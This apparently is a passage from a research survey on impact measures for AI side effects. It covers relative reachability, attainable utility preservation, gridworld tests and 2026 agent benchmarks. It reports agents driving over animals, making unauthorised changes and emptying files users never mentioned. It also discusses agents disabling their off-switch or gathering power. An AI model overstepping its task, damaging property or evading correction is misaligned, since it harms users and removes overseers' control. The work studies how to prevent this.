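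It is less clear that this second penalty gives up objectivity. A chemist can test for toxicity without asking people what they want, just as a clerk can count moved lessons. But we measure toxicity rather than mass or smell because people don't want to be poisoned, so the choice of what to calculate depends on values even though the calculation is value-agnostic. If objectivity only concerns the calculation, toxic mass is a counterexample to Shah's claim within this one factory. The claim must then depend on how hard it is to write such a list for every catastrophe an agent might cause.

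Filan gives the third example. If a butterfly flaps its wings and the weather all over the Earth is different a year later, that probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but an agent deliberately arranging for a hurricane to hit an important city should. Filan asked Krakovna what distinguishes the two cases, other than that people care about one and not the other.

The butterfly and the agent that steers a hurricane also differ in how much they change the probability that the city is hit. Lindner and colleagues, developing a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of comparing one course of events with another. Suppose the city has a 2% chance of being hit in any given year. The butterfly affects which storms form, but as far as anyone could know beforehand, the chance is still about 2%. The agent raises it to nearly 100%. These changes,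 about zero and about 98 percentage points, can be calculated without any information about what people want. When Lindner and colleagues wrote, they knew of no impact measure that worked this way.

This comparison separates control from accidental influence, but not harmful control from harmless control. An agent that steers a rain cloud over an empty stretch of ocean, where rain also had a 2% chance, gets the same 98 points. Much useful work also consists of making unlikely things likely. A bridge has practically no chance of existing unless someone builds it, and is nearly certain to exist if a competent builder sets out to build it. To penalise the hurricane more than the bridge, the designer needs variables that the hurricane changes more, such as the number of people killed. Shah's conflict is hardest to escape here, because a penalty on control as such penalises what makes an agent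 useful.

### What tests of agents count

Researchers who test AI agents for side effects have to make this choice because they need a list of things to count. They made it in different ways for three benchmarks from 2026.

Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, had nine language models each control two tractors on a simulated farm. Their main task was to bring in corn. When an animal stood in the way, the autopilot stopped and the model decided what to do. Driving over the animal used no extra fuel, going round it usually used 2 units, and leaving the pasture used more. The tractors had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. The same rules applied to hay bales, while hitting a rock used 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor.

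All nine models avoided almost all the rocks, so they understood the controls and the prices. They drove over between 0.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the animals they met. The models' ranking depends on what one counts.

| Model | Animals driven over | Hay bales driven over | Neighbour's crops taken per shift (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 1.9 |
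| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 4.3 |

Terra comes first if only animals count, barely ahead of Sol. If bales count as well, Sol is far ahead. If only the neighbour's crops count, Sonnet 5 does better than Terra, although Sonnet 5 killed 36 animals over 30 shifts and Terra killed 3. Sonnet 5's result for crops may be weak evidence of respect for property, because Sonnet 5 also brought in the fewest crops of its own.

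Brazilek and colleagues grade animals, rocks, stolen crops, deliveries and fuel, and record the bales only for comparison. In the count of animals killed, a mouse counts as much as a cow. The total also hides the fact that all nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. The paper suggests that the models were partly protecting the farmer's assets, and concedes that they may have regarded some of the wild animals as pests.

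What the models treated as a side effect depended heavily on how the instructions described the job. One version said that the crew would be scored on its morality, without defining the word, and another left this out. Neither mentioned animals. Five of the six reasoning models compared killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met when the moral criterion was included, and all six killed more than 84% when it was left out. The criterion made no significant difference to how much they took from the neighbour. Brazilek and colleagues think this is because the autopilot stopped to present each animal as a trade-off but never interrupted the theft. Removing a four-point section on driving mechanics from the moral version lowered Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 18% to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to 4%.

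*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tries to avoid judging harm. It covers 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers specified which changes the user had authorised, and a program counts any other change as collateral damage, apart from some routine bookkeeping. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, on tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked before acting.

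If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate of collateral damage halves to 7.6%, and the ranking of some models changes. GLM-5 caused collateral damage in fewer runs than GPT-5.4-mini (11.9% against 17.4%), but caused damage visible outside the workspace in more runs (8.0% against 6.0%). Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference in visible damage is 16 runs against 12 and could easily be due to chance.

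The program doesn't have to assess harm because the permission list already reflects a judgment about what the user wants. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the benchmark counts the comment as a violation, though some users would be glad of it. The paper acknowledges that its boundary is not the same as what a thoughtful human assistant might do. Three outside annotators checked a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but reached no majority on some others.

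Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, wrote a separate harm test for each of 150 coding tasks, because what counts as harm depends on the task. In one task, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and doesn't add the same content twice if someone runs it again. An agent meets the second condition by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to touch. On average, the agents tested completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused that harm, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Each test also checks for only one harm, so an agent that leaves the source file alone but damages something else still passes.

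These teams counted deaths and thefts, departures from a permission list, or a harm specific to each task. None used a general measure of change. This fits the view that useful variables come from human concerns, but it is weak evidence because the teams wanted results that readers would care about and did not look for a value-free measure that might have done as well.

### Does common knowledge settle the choice?

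The best objection to the view is that we can ignore air molecules without a theory of values. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because these predict what the gas will do, whatever anyone wants from it. Similarly, a robot's designer can use tables and vases as variables because they hold together, stay where someone puts them and are easy to track, unlike a collection made up of half a vase and some of the air beside it. The designer can therefore get much of the way from a full physical description to an everyday one without asking what the task author cares about. Filan's argument starts from the molecules, which makes the remaining choice look larger than it is.

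But variables chosen for prediction don't settle the cases above, because they include the bucket and both vases without marking any of them as special. Common knowledge can help here too, since everyone knows that people treasure heirlooms and don't want to be poisoned, but that is still knowledge of what people care about. A gardener can know without an ethical theory that a client would mind losing her roses, though only because he knows something about clients. The objection shows that a designer doesn't need a theory of values, but not that the designer can choose a representation without any information about what people value.

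Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that somebody has to choose a representation, that the choice has to follow what people care about, and that making the choice is as hard as learning people's values.

The arguments firmly support the claim that some choice of representation is necessary. The permutation proof establishes this for measures that compare states alone, and Filan's argument shows that using the most detailed description available does not avoid the choice. But these arguments leave open the possibility of choosing variables because they are easy to measure or good for prediction, rather than because they matter.

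Whether the choice of representation has to follow human concerns depends on what the measure is for. The bucket, vase and factory examples show that a measure can't rank modest side effects as the task author would unless its variables carry some information about the author's concerns, though they may do so by luck, as when the most poisonous waste is also the heaviest. For very large harms, a crude list of variables might be enough. Naiff and Goel give the example of the moon disappearing, which would count as high impact even for people who don't care about the moon itself, because it would affect many things they do care about. A hurricane that destroys a city would likewise change variables such as traffic, electricity use and prices, whatever the designer's reason for including them.

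However, a new railway or a vaccination campaign would change many of the same variables. A penalty that forbids all such changes is acceptable to someone who only wants a robot to fetch boxes, but someone who wants an AI system to help build a railway needs a measure that distinguishes the railway from the hurricane. Human concerns therefore become harder to leave out as the task becomes more ambitious.

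The claim that choosing a representation is as hard as learning values has the least support. Naiff and Goel point out that complete knowledge of people's values would probably be enough to solve the side-effect problem, so choosing a representation should be no harder than learning those values. Filan suspects that, conversely, a good representation would contain nearly all the information that value learning requires. But a system could know which variables matter without knowing which changes to them are good. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the controller of their factory finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. From a list of important variables that includes carbon dioxide, the controller could learn that the change is important but not that it is welcome, and an impact penalty would discourage it.

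By a rough calculation, picking 10 yes-or-no variables from 1,000 candidates takes about 78 bits of information, while specifying an arbitrary ranking, from best to worst, of the 1,024 states they define takes about 8,770 bits. Real preferences are much more regular than an arbitrary ranking, so the true gap is smaller. The calculation also assumes that someone has already supplied the 1,000 candidates, and it doesn't measure how hard each bit is to obtain.

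Naiff and Goel offer other reasons to expect the task to be easier. An impact measure can be inexact as long as it steers the agent towards low-impact behaviour, whereas errors in a full account of human values may do more damage. They also think combining the views of many people is easier for impact than for values, because a cautious designer can count an act as having an impact if it affects anybody. That rule may work for catastrophes, but it doesn't help with everyday choices such as the one between the two repairs to the university timetable, since both affect somebody.

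The tests of agents don't settle whether choosing variables is easier than learning values. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, language models wrote the harm tests and other models graded their quality, so finding suitable things to check was easy enough to automate. In Brazilek and colleagues' game, the word "morality" alone was enough to make most of the reasoning models spare the animals. But these models had learned from vast amounts of human writing and may have picked up a good deal about human values. Their success could mean that choosing variables is the easier task, or that both have become easier.

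Krakovna, who regards value-agnosticism as unnecessary, says she is not very certain whether building preferences into an impact measure is easier than learning values in general. The answer probably depends on how much the designer expects of the measure. Listing students' afternoons and teachers' mornings as variables takes little knowledge of a university. Choosing between the two timetable repairs as the university would also requires knowing how many disrupted afternoons are as bad as one disrupted morning, and whether that number changes in the week before exams. Each such weight brings the penalty closer to a full description of what the university wants from its timetable, and a designer who had to supply them all would do much of the work the minimal-change rule was meant to avoid.

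## The view that lost options, not altered features, should be counted

A university would need such weights only if the impact of a repair depended on which features of the timetable it altered. Turner thinks it is a mistake to measure impact by comparing states of the world. In his essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he recalls wanting to know which events have a large impact, but asking the easier question of how different two states of the world are. He now thinks it is better to ask why people regard some events as a big deal.

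He answers that an event matters to people when it changes how well they can get what they want, which he calls their attainable utility. Against the rival idea that impact means a change in the identity of objects, he lists counterexamples such as losing one's keys, failing a critical exam and going blind. Very little of the world changes in these cases, but the person can do much less afterwards. The displaced air molecules in Filan's argument don't count, because they don't affect anyone's ability to get what they want.

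A reader of the essay gave a similar example. A pile of money fifty steps away is worth about the same to its owner whether it is to the north or the south. If the money is on the Moon, the owner can't reach it, and moving it several light years to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to him.

This theory is about why people find events important, and it does not yet include a design for an AI system. Another reader objected that an AI system would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out how an action affects people's attainable utility, but could compare states without such an understanding. Turner agreed that inferring these effects directly looks hard and suggested looking for a design that avoids doing so. What people can get may also differ from what they think they can get. Someone about to drive off a cliff will lower his estimate of his prospects once he notices the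 cliff, so a system designed to preserve that estimate would have a reason to distract him. Turner accepts that the formal theory is not good enough to serve as an AI system's explicit objective.

The measures that researchers have tested are based on the agent's own options rather than people's. They rely on the further assumption that an agent that keeps its own options open will usually leave people's options open too.

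### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another:

reach(x, y) = max E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. Values of γ below 1 make distant states count for less. E is the average over chance events, and "max" means the agent takes the best route available. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability of ever reaching the state.

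An obvious penalty is 1 − reach(s, b), which expresses how hard it is to get from the current state s back to the baseline b. Its fault is that one irreversible act already brings it to the maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase then has nothing to lose by breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at all n states, not only the baseline:

d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

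The sum runs over every state x. Each term is how much harder x is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Because of the "max" with 0, states that are easier to reach add nothing to the sum.

The vase can be in place, moved or broken. With γ = 1, moving it incurs a penalty of 0, because the agent can still reach all three states. Breaking it incurs a penalty of 2/3, because the agent can no longer reach two of the three. With two such vases there are nine states. Breaking one vase puts six of them out of reach, for a penalty of 6/9, and breaking both gives 8/9. Each broken vase raises the penalty, but by less than the one before.

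It matters that the formula compares states one by one, because the total number of reachable states can stay the same even when some are lost. If an agent destroys a dish of sushi and leaves a vase in its place, for example, it may be able to reach as many states as before, but they are different states.

### Counting the goals an agent can still achieve

Turner first proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He wanted a measure that would also restrain an AI system from improving itself, protecting itself and acquiring resources. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) formalized and tested the idea. It starts from the observation that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve another, seemingly unrelated one. Someone who goes hiking, for example, can't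 get to the airport as quickly. If such links are common, an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

AUP needs a set of auxiliary rewards, which are goals used only to measure impact. For each of them, let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the agent could expect to collect under goal i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and pursued goal i from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

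penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives

total reward = task reward − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The usual choice of scale(s) is the sum of all the values Q_i(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing for one step. In most of the test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the run, after which the agent can't achieve anything under any auxiliary goal. The penalty before scaling then equals the scale, so the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1.

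Relative reachability is nearly a special case of AUP. If there is one auxiliary goal per state, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, the agent's ability to achieve the goals is the reachability of the states. The remaining difference is that AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because it takes the absolute value of each change.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in what an agent can achieve because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from, for example, hiding or disabling its off-switch. If the agent would be shut down when it does nothing, either action increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about improvements that people want.

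### What the gridworlds tested

Both groups ran their agents in gridworlds, small test worlds made of squares. In the Box world of Krakovna and colleagues, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent loses a point for every step. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

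The simple penalty for failing to return to the baseline did not stop the agent from taking the short route, whichever baseline the researchers used. Even if the agent pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility got the agent to take the longer route with every baseline, because pushing the box into the corner rules out more states and goals than the longer route does.

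In these tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. That score reflected what the designer really wanted, so the results show how well each measure can perform when someone who can see that score sets the weight.

Turner and colleagues used five worlds. In each trial, they drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome.

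| World | What the agent should not do | AUP | AUP, losses only | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Damage | Bump into a person pacing back and forth | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Correction | Disable its off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
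| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

An agent without a penalty passes the last two worlds because it has no reason to misbehave there. These worlds test whether a penalty creates a bad incentive of its own. Relative reachability failed Offset because of the inaction baseline used with it, which is chosen separately from the deviation measure. It failed Correction because it doesn't count gains, and the version of AUP that penalizes only losses failed for the same reason.

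The full version of AUP had a perfect model of its environment and compared outcomes several steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the Correction task because it compared outcomes only one step ahead.

These results don't show that counting goals works better than counting states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains, and they credit AUP's better results to those choices. Krakovna and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ran the off-switch world with the inaction baseline. Under both measures, agents disabled the switch when only losses were penalized and left it alone when every change was penalized.

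More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to avoid side effects. If the ability to achieve one goal were nearly unrelated to the ability to achieve another, an agent would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that one was enough in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

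This supports the idea that many goals depend on the same abilities, but the five small worlds also made the task easy. Their states record little more than the positions of the agent and one or two objects, so a random reward over those states will almost always depend on where the crate is. The designers had left the dust, the air and the colour of the crate out of the states before any random rewards were generated.

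### What relabelling leaves unchanged

Relative reachability and AUP depend on which states lead to which, so the permutation proof does not apply to them.

To state the invariance precisely, let f be a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Suppose the transitions move with the labels, so that an action leads from f(x) to f(y) with the same probability as it led from x to y before. Every route then has the same length and the same chance of success as its counterpart, which gives

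reach(f(x), f(y)) = reach(x, y)

Relative reachability sums one term per state, so relabelling the states changes only the order of the sum. AUP's penalty also stays the same if the auxiliary rewards are relabelled along with the states. If the designer draws each state's reward independently from the same range, relabelling can change individual draws but not the average penalty.

This helps with the staircase lamp, where the choice of variables decided whether flipping one switch or both was the smaller change. If the agent can flip one switch per step and γ is 0.99, relative reachability measured against the original state gives each solution a penalty of (1 − γ²)/4, or about 0.005. The penalties are the same whichever pair of variables the designer uses, but the solutions tie.

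Ties are likely wherever changes are easy to undo. With γ = 1, both timetable repairs get a penalty of 0, because the scheduler can move every lesson back. With a smaller γ, the result depends on what the designer treats as a single step. If the scheduler can replace any timetable with any other by uploading one file, all timetables are one step apart, and every change gets the same small penalty, as it does under the drastic distance. The 120 disrupted afternoons need not affect what the scheduler can do next.

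The choice of units can still affect the penalty. Turner and colleagues prove that AUP gives the same result if all auxiliary rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, provided the scale changes with them, but multiplying only one reward can change the result. Suppose one reward is for moving a box as far as possible and another is for warming a room. Recording the distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies only the box reward by 100, which gives it a hundred times its former influence on the penalty.

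### The vase and the file

Both measures depend on the representation's grain, meaning how finely it divides the world into states. Changing the grain changes the number of states, whereas relabelling does not.

A room contains a vase and a computer that holds one file. The file is either present or permanently deleted. The vase is either broken or standing in one of n recorded orientations, and the agent can turn it freely while it is intact. The agent can initially reach all 2(n + 1) states. Breaking the vase leaves only two reachable, a loss of n/(n + 1) of the states. Deleting the file makes half of the states unreachable, whatever the value of n. With γ = 1, these fractions are the penalties under relative reachability.

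If the designer records only whether the vase is intact, n is 1, and breaking the vase and deleting the file both score 0.5. If the designer records nine orientations, breaking the vase scores 0.9 and deleting the file still scores 0.5, even though the vase is no more fragile or valuable than before.

Random goals lead to the same problem. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of k states is worth k/(k + 1) on average. A patient agent will settle in the best state it can reach, so when the number of reachable states shrinks, its average loss is the drop in k/(k + 1). The last two columns of the table give this loss.

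| What the designer records about the vase | States lost: vase broken | States lost: file deleted | Average value lost: vase broken | Average value lost: file deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 intact state, 1 broken state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 9 intact states, 1 broken state | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.043 |
| 9 intact states, 90 broken states | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 |

In the second row, breaking the vase loses 6.6 times as much value as deleting the file. In the third row, the designer also records 90 arrangements of the pieces, and the agent can move the pieces from any arrangement to any other. Breaking the vase then loses only about a tenth as much value as deleting the file, because the agent can still reach so many states afterward. A vase can be in pieces in far more ways than it can be whole, so adding physical detail may well reduce the measured loss from breaking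 it relative to deleting the file.

Fixing the goals in advance could avoid the problem. If one auxiliary goal is worth 1 whenever the vase is intact, regardless of its orientation, recording more orientations doesn't change the penalty. But then a person has decided that being intact matters and orientation doesn't. Drawing goals at random from the recorded states removes the need for that decision, but then it is hard to keep the penalty from depending on how finely the states are recorded.

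Krakovna reached a similar conclusion when she tried to clarify Turner's claim that AUP does not depend on the representation. In her example, a goal that rewards having a vase in the room gives the same result if the representation starts to distinguish green vases from blue ones, but a random goal over the finer states may reward one colour more than the other. On her analysis, AUP is independent of the representation only if the designer defines it over the coarsest description that still captures the true reward. The same holds for relative reachability if it can treat a whole group of states, such as all those with a vase, as one target.

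Turner's essay also restricts the representation, but more loosely. The representation can't be ridiculous, for example by treating everything as a single state, but any other will work if it lets people represent what they care about. That is enough for a theory about people whose goals are already given. For random goals, the representation must also leave out most of what people don't care about, which takes some knowledge of their concerns.

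### Air molecules, power and cats

Outside a gridworld, a detailed description of the world would consist mostly of things nobody cares about. Krakovna's main worry about impact measures is that these things would outweigh the rest, and that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

The room with the vase shows how that could happen. Suppose the designer records one intact and one broken state for the vase, but 1,000 patterns of dust on a shelf, which the agent can rearrange. Whether or not the vase is whole, the agent can now find a dust pattern that scores almost 1 on nearly any random goal. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the average best value by only 0.00025, compared with 0.133 before. Varnishing the shelf, which fixes the dust in place permanently, lowers it by about 0.2, some 800 times as much. The disparity is smaller under relative reachability,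 with a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0.999 for varnishing the shelf, but varnishing still gets the larger penalty, which almost anybody would consider the wrong ranking.

Filan concludes that the distribution of goals is in effect a representation. If it is too far from what people care about, the penalty will either rule out anything useful or fail to prevent harm. In the shelf example, a weight λ high enough to protect the vase would also forbid the varnish, and one low enough to allow the varnish would leave the vase unprotected.

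Turner thinks these objections still treat AUP as a measure of effects on the world. He asked both critics what would happen with a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that her objection doesn't apply to this goal, because it isn't random. The goal's value doesn't depend on air molecules or on how finely states are split, but it doesn't depend on vases either. Breaking the vase or deleting the file leaves the agent as able to stay switched on as before, so AUP with this goal penalizes neither.

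That would be a poor result for a measure meant to protect vases, but this is mostly not Turner's purpose. He distinguishes between using an impact measure to stop a very capable AI system from seeking power on a catastrophic scale and using one to discourage particular side effects. He made the distinction when another researcher asked about a vehicle that has to drive over a person, some pigeons or some cats, and doubted that an agent could choose correctly just by adding up lost options. Turner thinks that a clean solution to the power problem, if there is one, won't need a description of what things mean to people. Fully solving the side-effect problem will, because people's values determine how pigeons compare with cats. Some side effects are also too far away to affect the agent. Turner remarks that even if AUP penalized broken vases, it would still miss one on the other side of the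 planet.

He is optimistic that the penalty will catch gains in power because power is useful for almost any goal. An agent that takes control of a city's electricity supply becomes better at achieving nearly everything, so its penalty should be large even if the auxiliary goals are nonsense. Shah, explaining AUP to others, said that the penalty does depend on states, but that one can describe its main effect without mentioning them, as discouraging agents from gathering resources and from changing the world irreversibly.

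Counting lost options is a good answer to the charge that everything depends on the choice of variables. No plausible redescription makes control of the electricity supply look trivial to an agent that needs electricity. But the size of the penalty still depends on the distribution of goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, going from 1,000 reachable states to 10,000 raises an agent's average best value by only about 0.0009, because the best of 1,000 draws is already close to 1. Falling from 1,000 states to 2 would lower it by about 0.33. In this simple case the measure barely changes after a tenfold gain in options, which is what a safeguard against power-seeking has to detect. The calculation leaves out the fact that power also lets an agent reach its targets sooner and more reliably. A designer could also draw goals with rare but very high rewards, but choosing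 that distribution would again mean deciding which gains should count.

For ordinary side effects, Turner's position ends up close to that of his critics. As early as 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested that a few auxiliary goals somewhat related to the task might be the practical option in more complex settings. In their example, a robot learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. In its next job, it is penalized for anything that would make it worse at those three tasks. Someone still has to choose training tasks that involve vases, even though no one has to list the accidents to avoid.

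### A goal that the agent learns later

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) interpret the goals a designer has to choose as the rewards that a human might have in mind. They describe a game between a human, who knows the true reward, and an assistant, who knows only a probability distribution D over those possible rewards. At a random moment the human reveals the true reward, and the assistant pursues it from then on. The problem is how the assistant should behave until that moment.

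Similarly, an Uber driver without a passenger does well to wait near many likely customers, and an empty restaurant does well to prepare for the range of orders it expects.

Suppose the human has the same chance p of revealing the reward at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant then acts optimally before the revelation if it maximises the following quantity over time, with a suitably adjusted discount:

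(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

R is a possible reward, R(s) is the value of state s under R, and V_R(s) is the most the assistant could achieve from s if R were the true reward. E is the average over D. The left-hand term favours states that are good on average under the possible goals. The right-hand term favours states from which the assistant could still do well once it learns the goal.

They also show that the same behaviour results from a reward in the familiar form of a task reward minus a penalty:

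E[R(s)] − (p / (1 − p)) · E[V_R(b) − V_R(s)]

The expected reward replaces the task reward, and the penalty is the average loss of attainable value compared with a baseline b. The weight λ, which designers otherwise find by trial and error, becomes p/(1 − p). If the assistant expects to learn the goal after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. If it expects to take two steps on average, the weight is 1. The concern for side effects then follows from the assistant not yet knowing what the human wants, so designers don't have to add it as a separate safeguard.

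AUP does not quite fit this formula, which uses the difference itself rather than its absolute value, so the assistant benefits from becoming more capable. That is harmless within the game, because the human reveals the goal at a time the assistant can't influence. A real agent might use its extra abilities to prevent people from correcting it, the risk that led Turner to penalize gains. The paper warns about this and acknowledges that it does not derive AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game.

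The result does explain the role of the auxiliary goals. They stand for D, which is explicitly a prior, meaning probabilities assigned in advance to what the human may turn out to want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. That method closely approximates the case where each possible goal is to reach one particular state and all states are equally likely to be the target.

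On that prior, the numbers for the vase and the file are probabilities. With one recorded orientation, half of the possible goals require an intact vase. With nine, 90% do, while the share that requires the file stays at 50%. A designer who adds eight orientations, perhaps only because the robot's camera can tell them apart, has therefore assumed that the author is much more likely to want the vase intact. The agent will act on that assumption even if nobody intended it.

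A designer who knows something about the owner can write down the prior directly. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the owner will later need the file and a 30% chance that she will want to use the vase, with each goal worth 1 if the agent can still serve it. Deleting the file then loses 0.7 in expected value and breaking the vase loses 0.3, however many orientations the representation contains. Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested a similar approach for relative reachability, in which each state has a weight learned from human feedback. In both cases, the ranking depends on a judgment about the owner instead of on the representation's grain.

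The choice of the prior D might make little practical difference. Turner and colleagues think existing methods produce behaviour that is "reasonably insensitive" to it. In the Options and Damage worlds, they compared an AUP agent with an agent that had no penalty. Each agent acted for ten steps before learning its true goal, and its score combined what it had earned by then with what it could still earn. Neither agent knew in advance which goals the researchers would use for scoring.

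When the true goal was to reach the target square without the unwanted side effect, AUP scored 472 points more in Options and 495 more in Damage. When the true goal was the exact opposite, it scored only 2 points less in Options and 20 less in Damage. An agent that avoids pushing the crate into the corner can still push it there later if someone asks.

Out of 1,000 random goals, AUP did better on 780 in Options but only 493 in Damage, where the median difference was slightly negative. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ. AUP did clearly better in both only for the goal that already specified the bad side effect, so the insensitivity they hope for remains unproven even in very small worlds. They also concede that D is hard to specify in practice.

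*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the structure of AUP but no longer generates the goals automatically. It replaces the values Q_i with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. To apply such a guarantee to the room with the vase and the file, someone would first have to decide whether a broken vase is undesirable.

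## The view that a rough or learned representation is enough

Some researchers accept that a useful measure of change needs information about people, but doubt that the information has to be complete or exact. Deciding whether a broken vase is undesirable, for example, takes some knowledge of its owner, but perhaps not much. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna says that preferences can enter an impact measure through the representation it is defined over, the weights on the options it counts, or both. She adds that a separate penalty might make an agent's reward easier to interpret.

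### Why an error in a penalty may cost less

Naiff and Goel's point that an impact measure can be inexact also came up in the discussion of Turner's essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. A reader argued that maximising a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic, while using slightly wrong auxiliary goals in a penalty probably would not be. Turner agreed, although he thinks his preferred approach needs no value learning.

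The penalty formula supports this argument because the deviation d(s, b) is 0 at the baseline whichever variables the designer uses. So if doing nothing keeps the world at the baseline, a mistaken list of variables gives the agent no new reason to act, whereas a mistaken goal can. For example, a robot's camera might count photographs of vases as well as intact vases. If the robot's goal is to maximise the count, it will cover the walls with photographs. But if it is only penalised for changing the count, it will leave the walls alone and still have a reason not to break a vase.

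A penalty can also work with poor proxies. In the earlier example, going round a vase lost the robot 2 points, and the weight λ had to stay below about 16.7 to let it make an omelette. Suppose the designer forgot to record vases but did record loud noises, and a breaking vase sets off the noise detector with probability p. The expected penalty for breaking the vase is pλ, so the robot goes round if pλ is above 2. With λ at 16, any p above 0.125 is enough, so the robot avoids the vase even if the detector misses six out of every seven breakages. If the detour lost it 10 points, p would have to be above 0.625.

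This tolerance depends on the mistaken variable staying correlated with the important one, and the agent may be able to break that correlation. A robot that plans ahead could push the vase onto a cushion, or break it and hang up a photograph to restore the camera's count. The controller that chose the toxic reaction because it produced less waste by mass exploited a similar mismatch between the measured variable and the important one. The more plans an agent can search through, the more likely it is to find one that does damage without changing the recorded variables.

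If nothing recorded is connected with the damage, p is 0 and no weight helps. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model leaves out the rug. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a real case in South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem became known only after the manufacturer had begun selling the robots in Asia. A heavier penalty on disturbing people would not have prevented the accident, because the robot mistook her hair for dust.

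An agent may still be able to protect something it doesn't represent if a person gives it feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent may then need to observe only the conditions that trigger the side effect. A robot that records only its own position and the box's could learn from complaints to keep the box off the squares of floor where a rug lies, but this would no longer protect the rug if someone moved it.

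### Many coarse variables

One way to avoid leaving out something important is to record a great many things. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to describe the world by millions or billions of variables takes this approach. They compare the probabilities of outcomes with the AI switched on and with it switched off:

R = max | P(v | on) − P(v | off) |

Here v is one combination of values for all the variables, and "max" picks the combination whose probability differs most.

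Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities to discount chaotic effects, just as probabilities separated the butterfly from the agent that steers a hurricane. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the day of a very close election, which helps tip his vote and the result to Alice. If Alice's chance of winning was 50% with or without the apricots, R is 0 for a description that records only the winner. If the AI rigs the count so that Alice is certain to win, R is 0.5.

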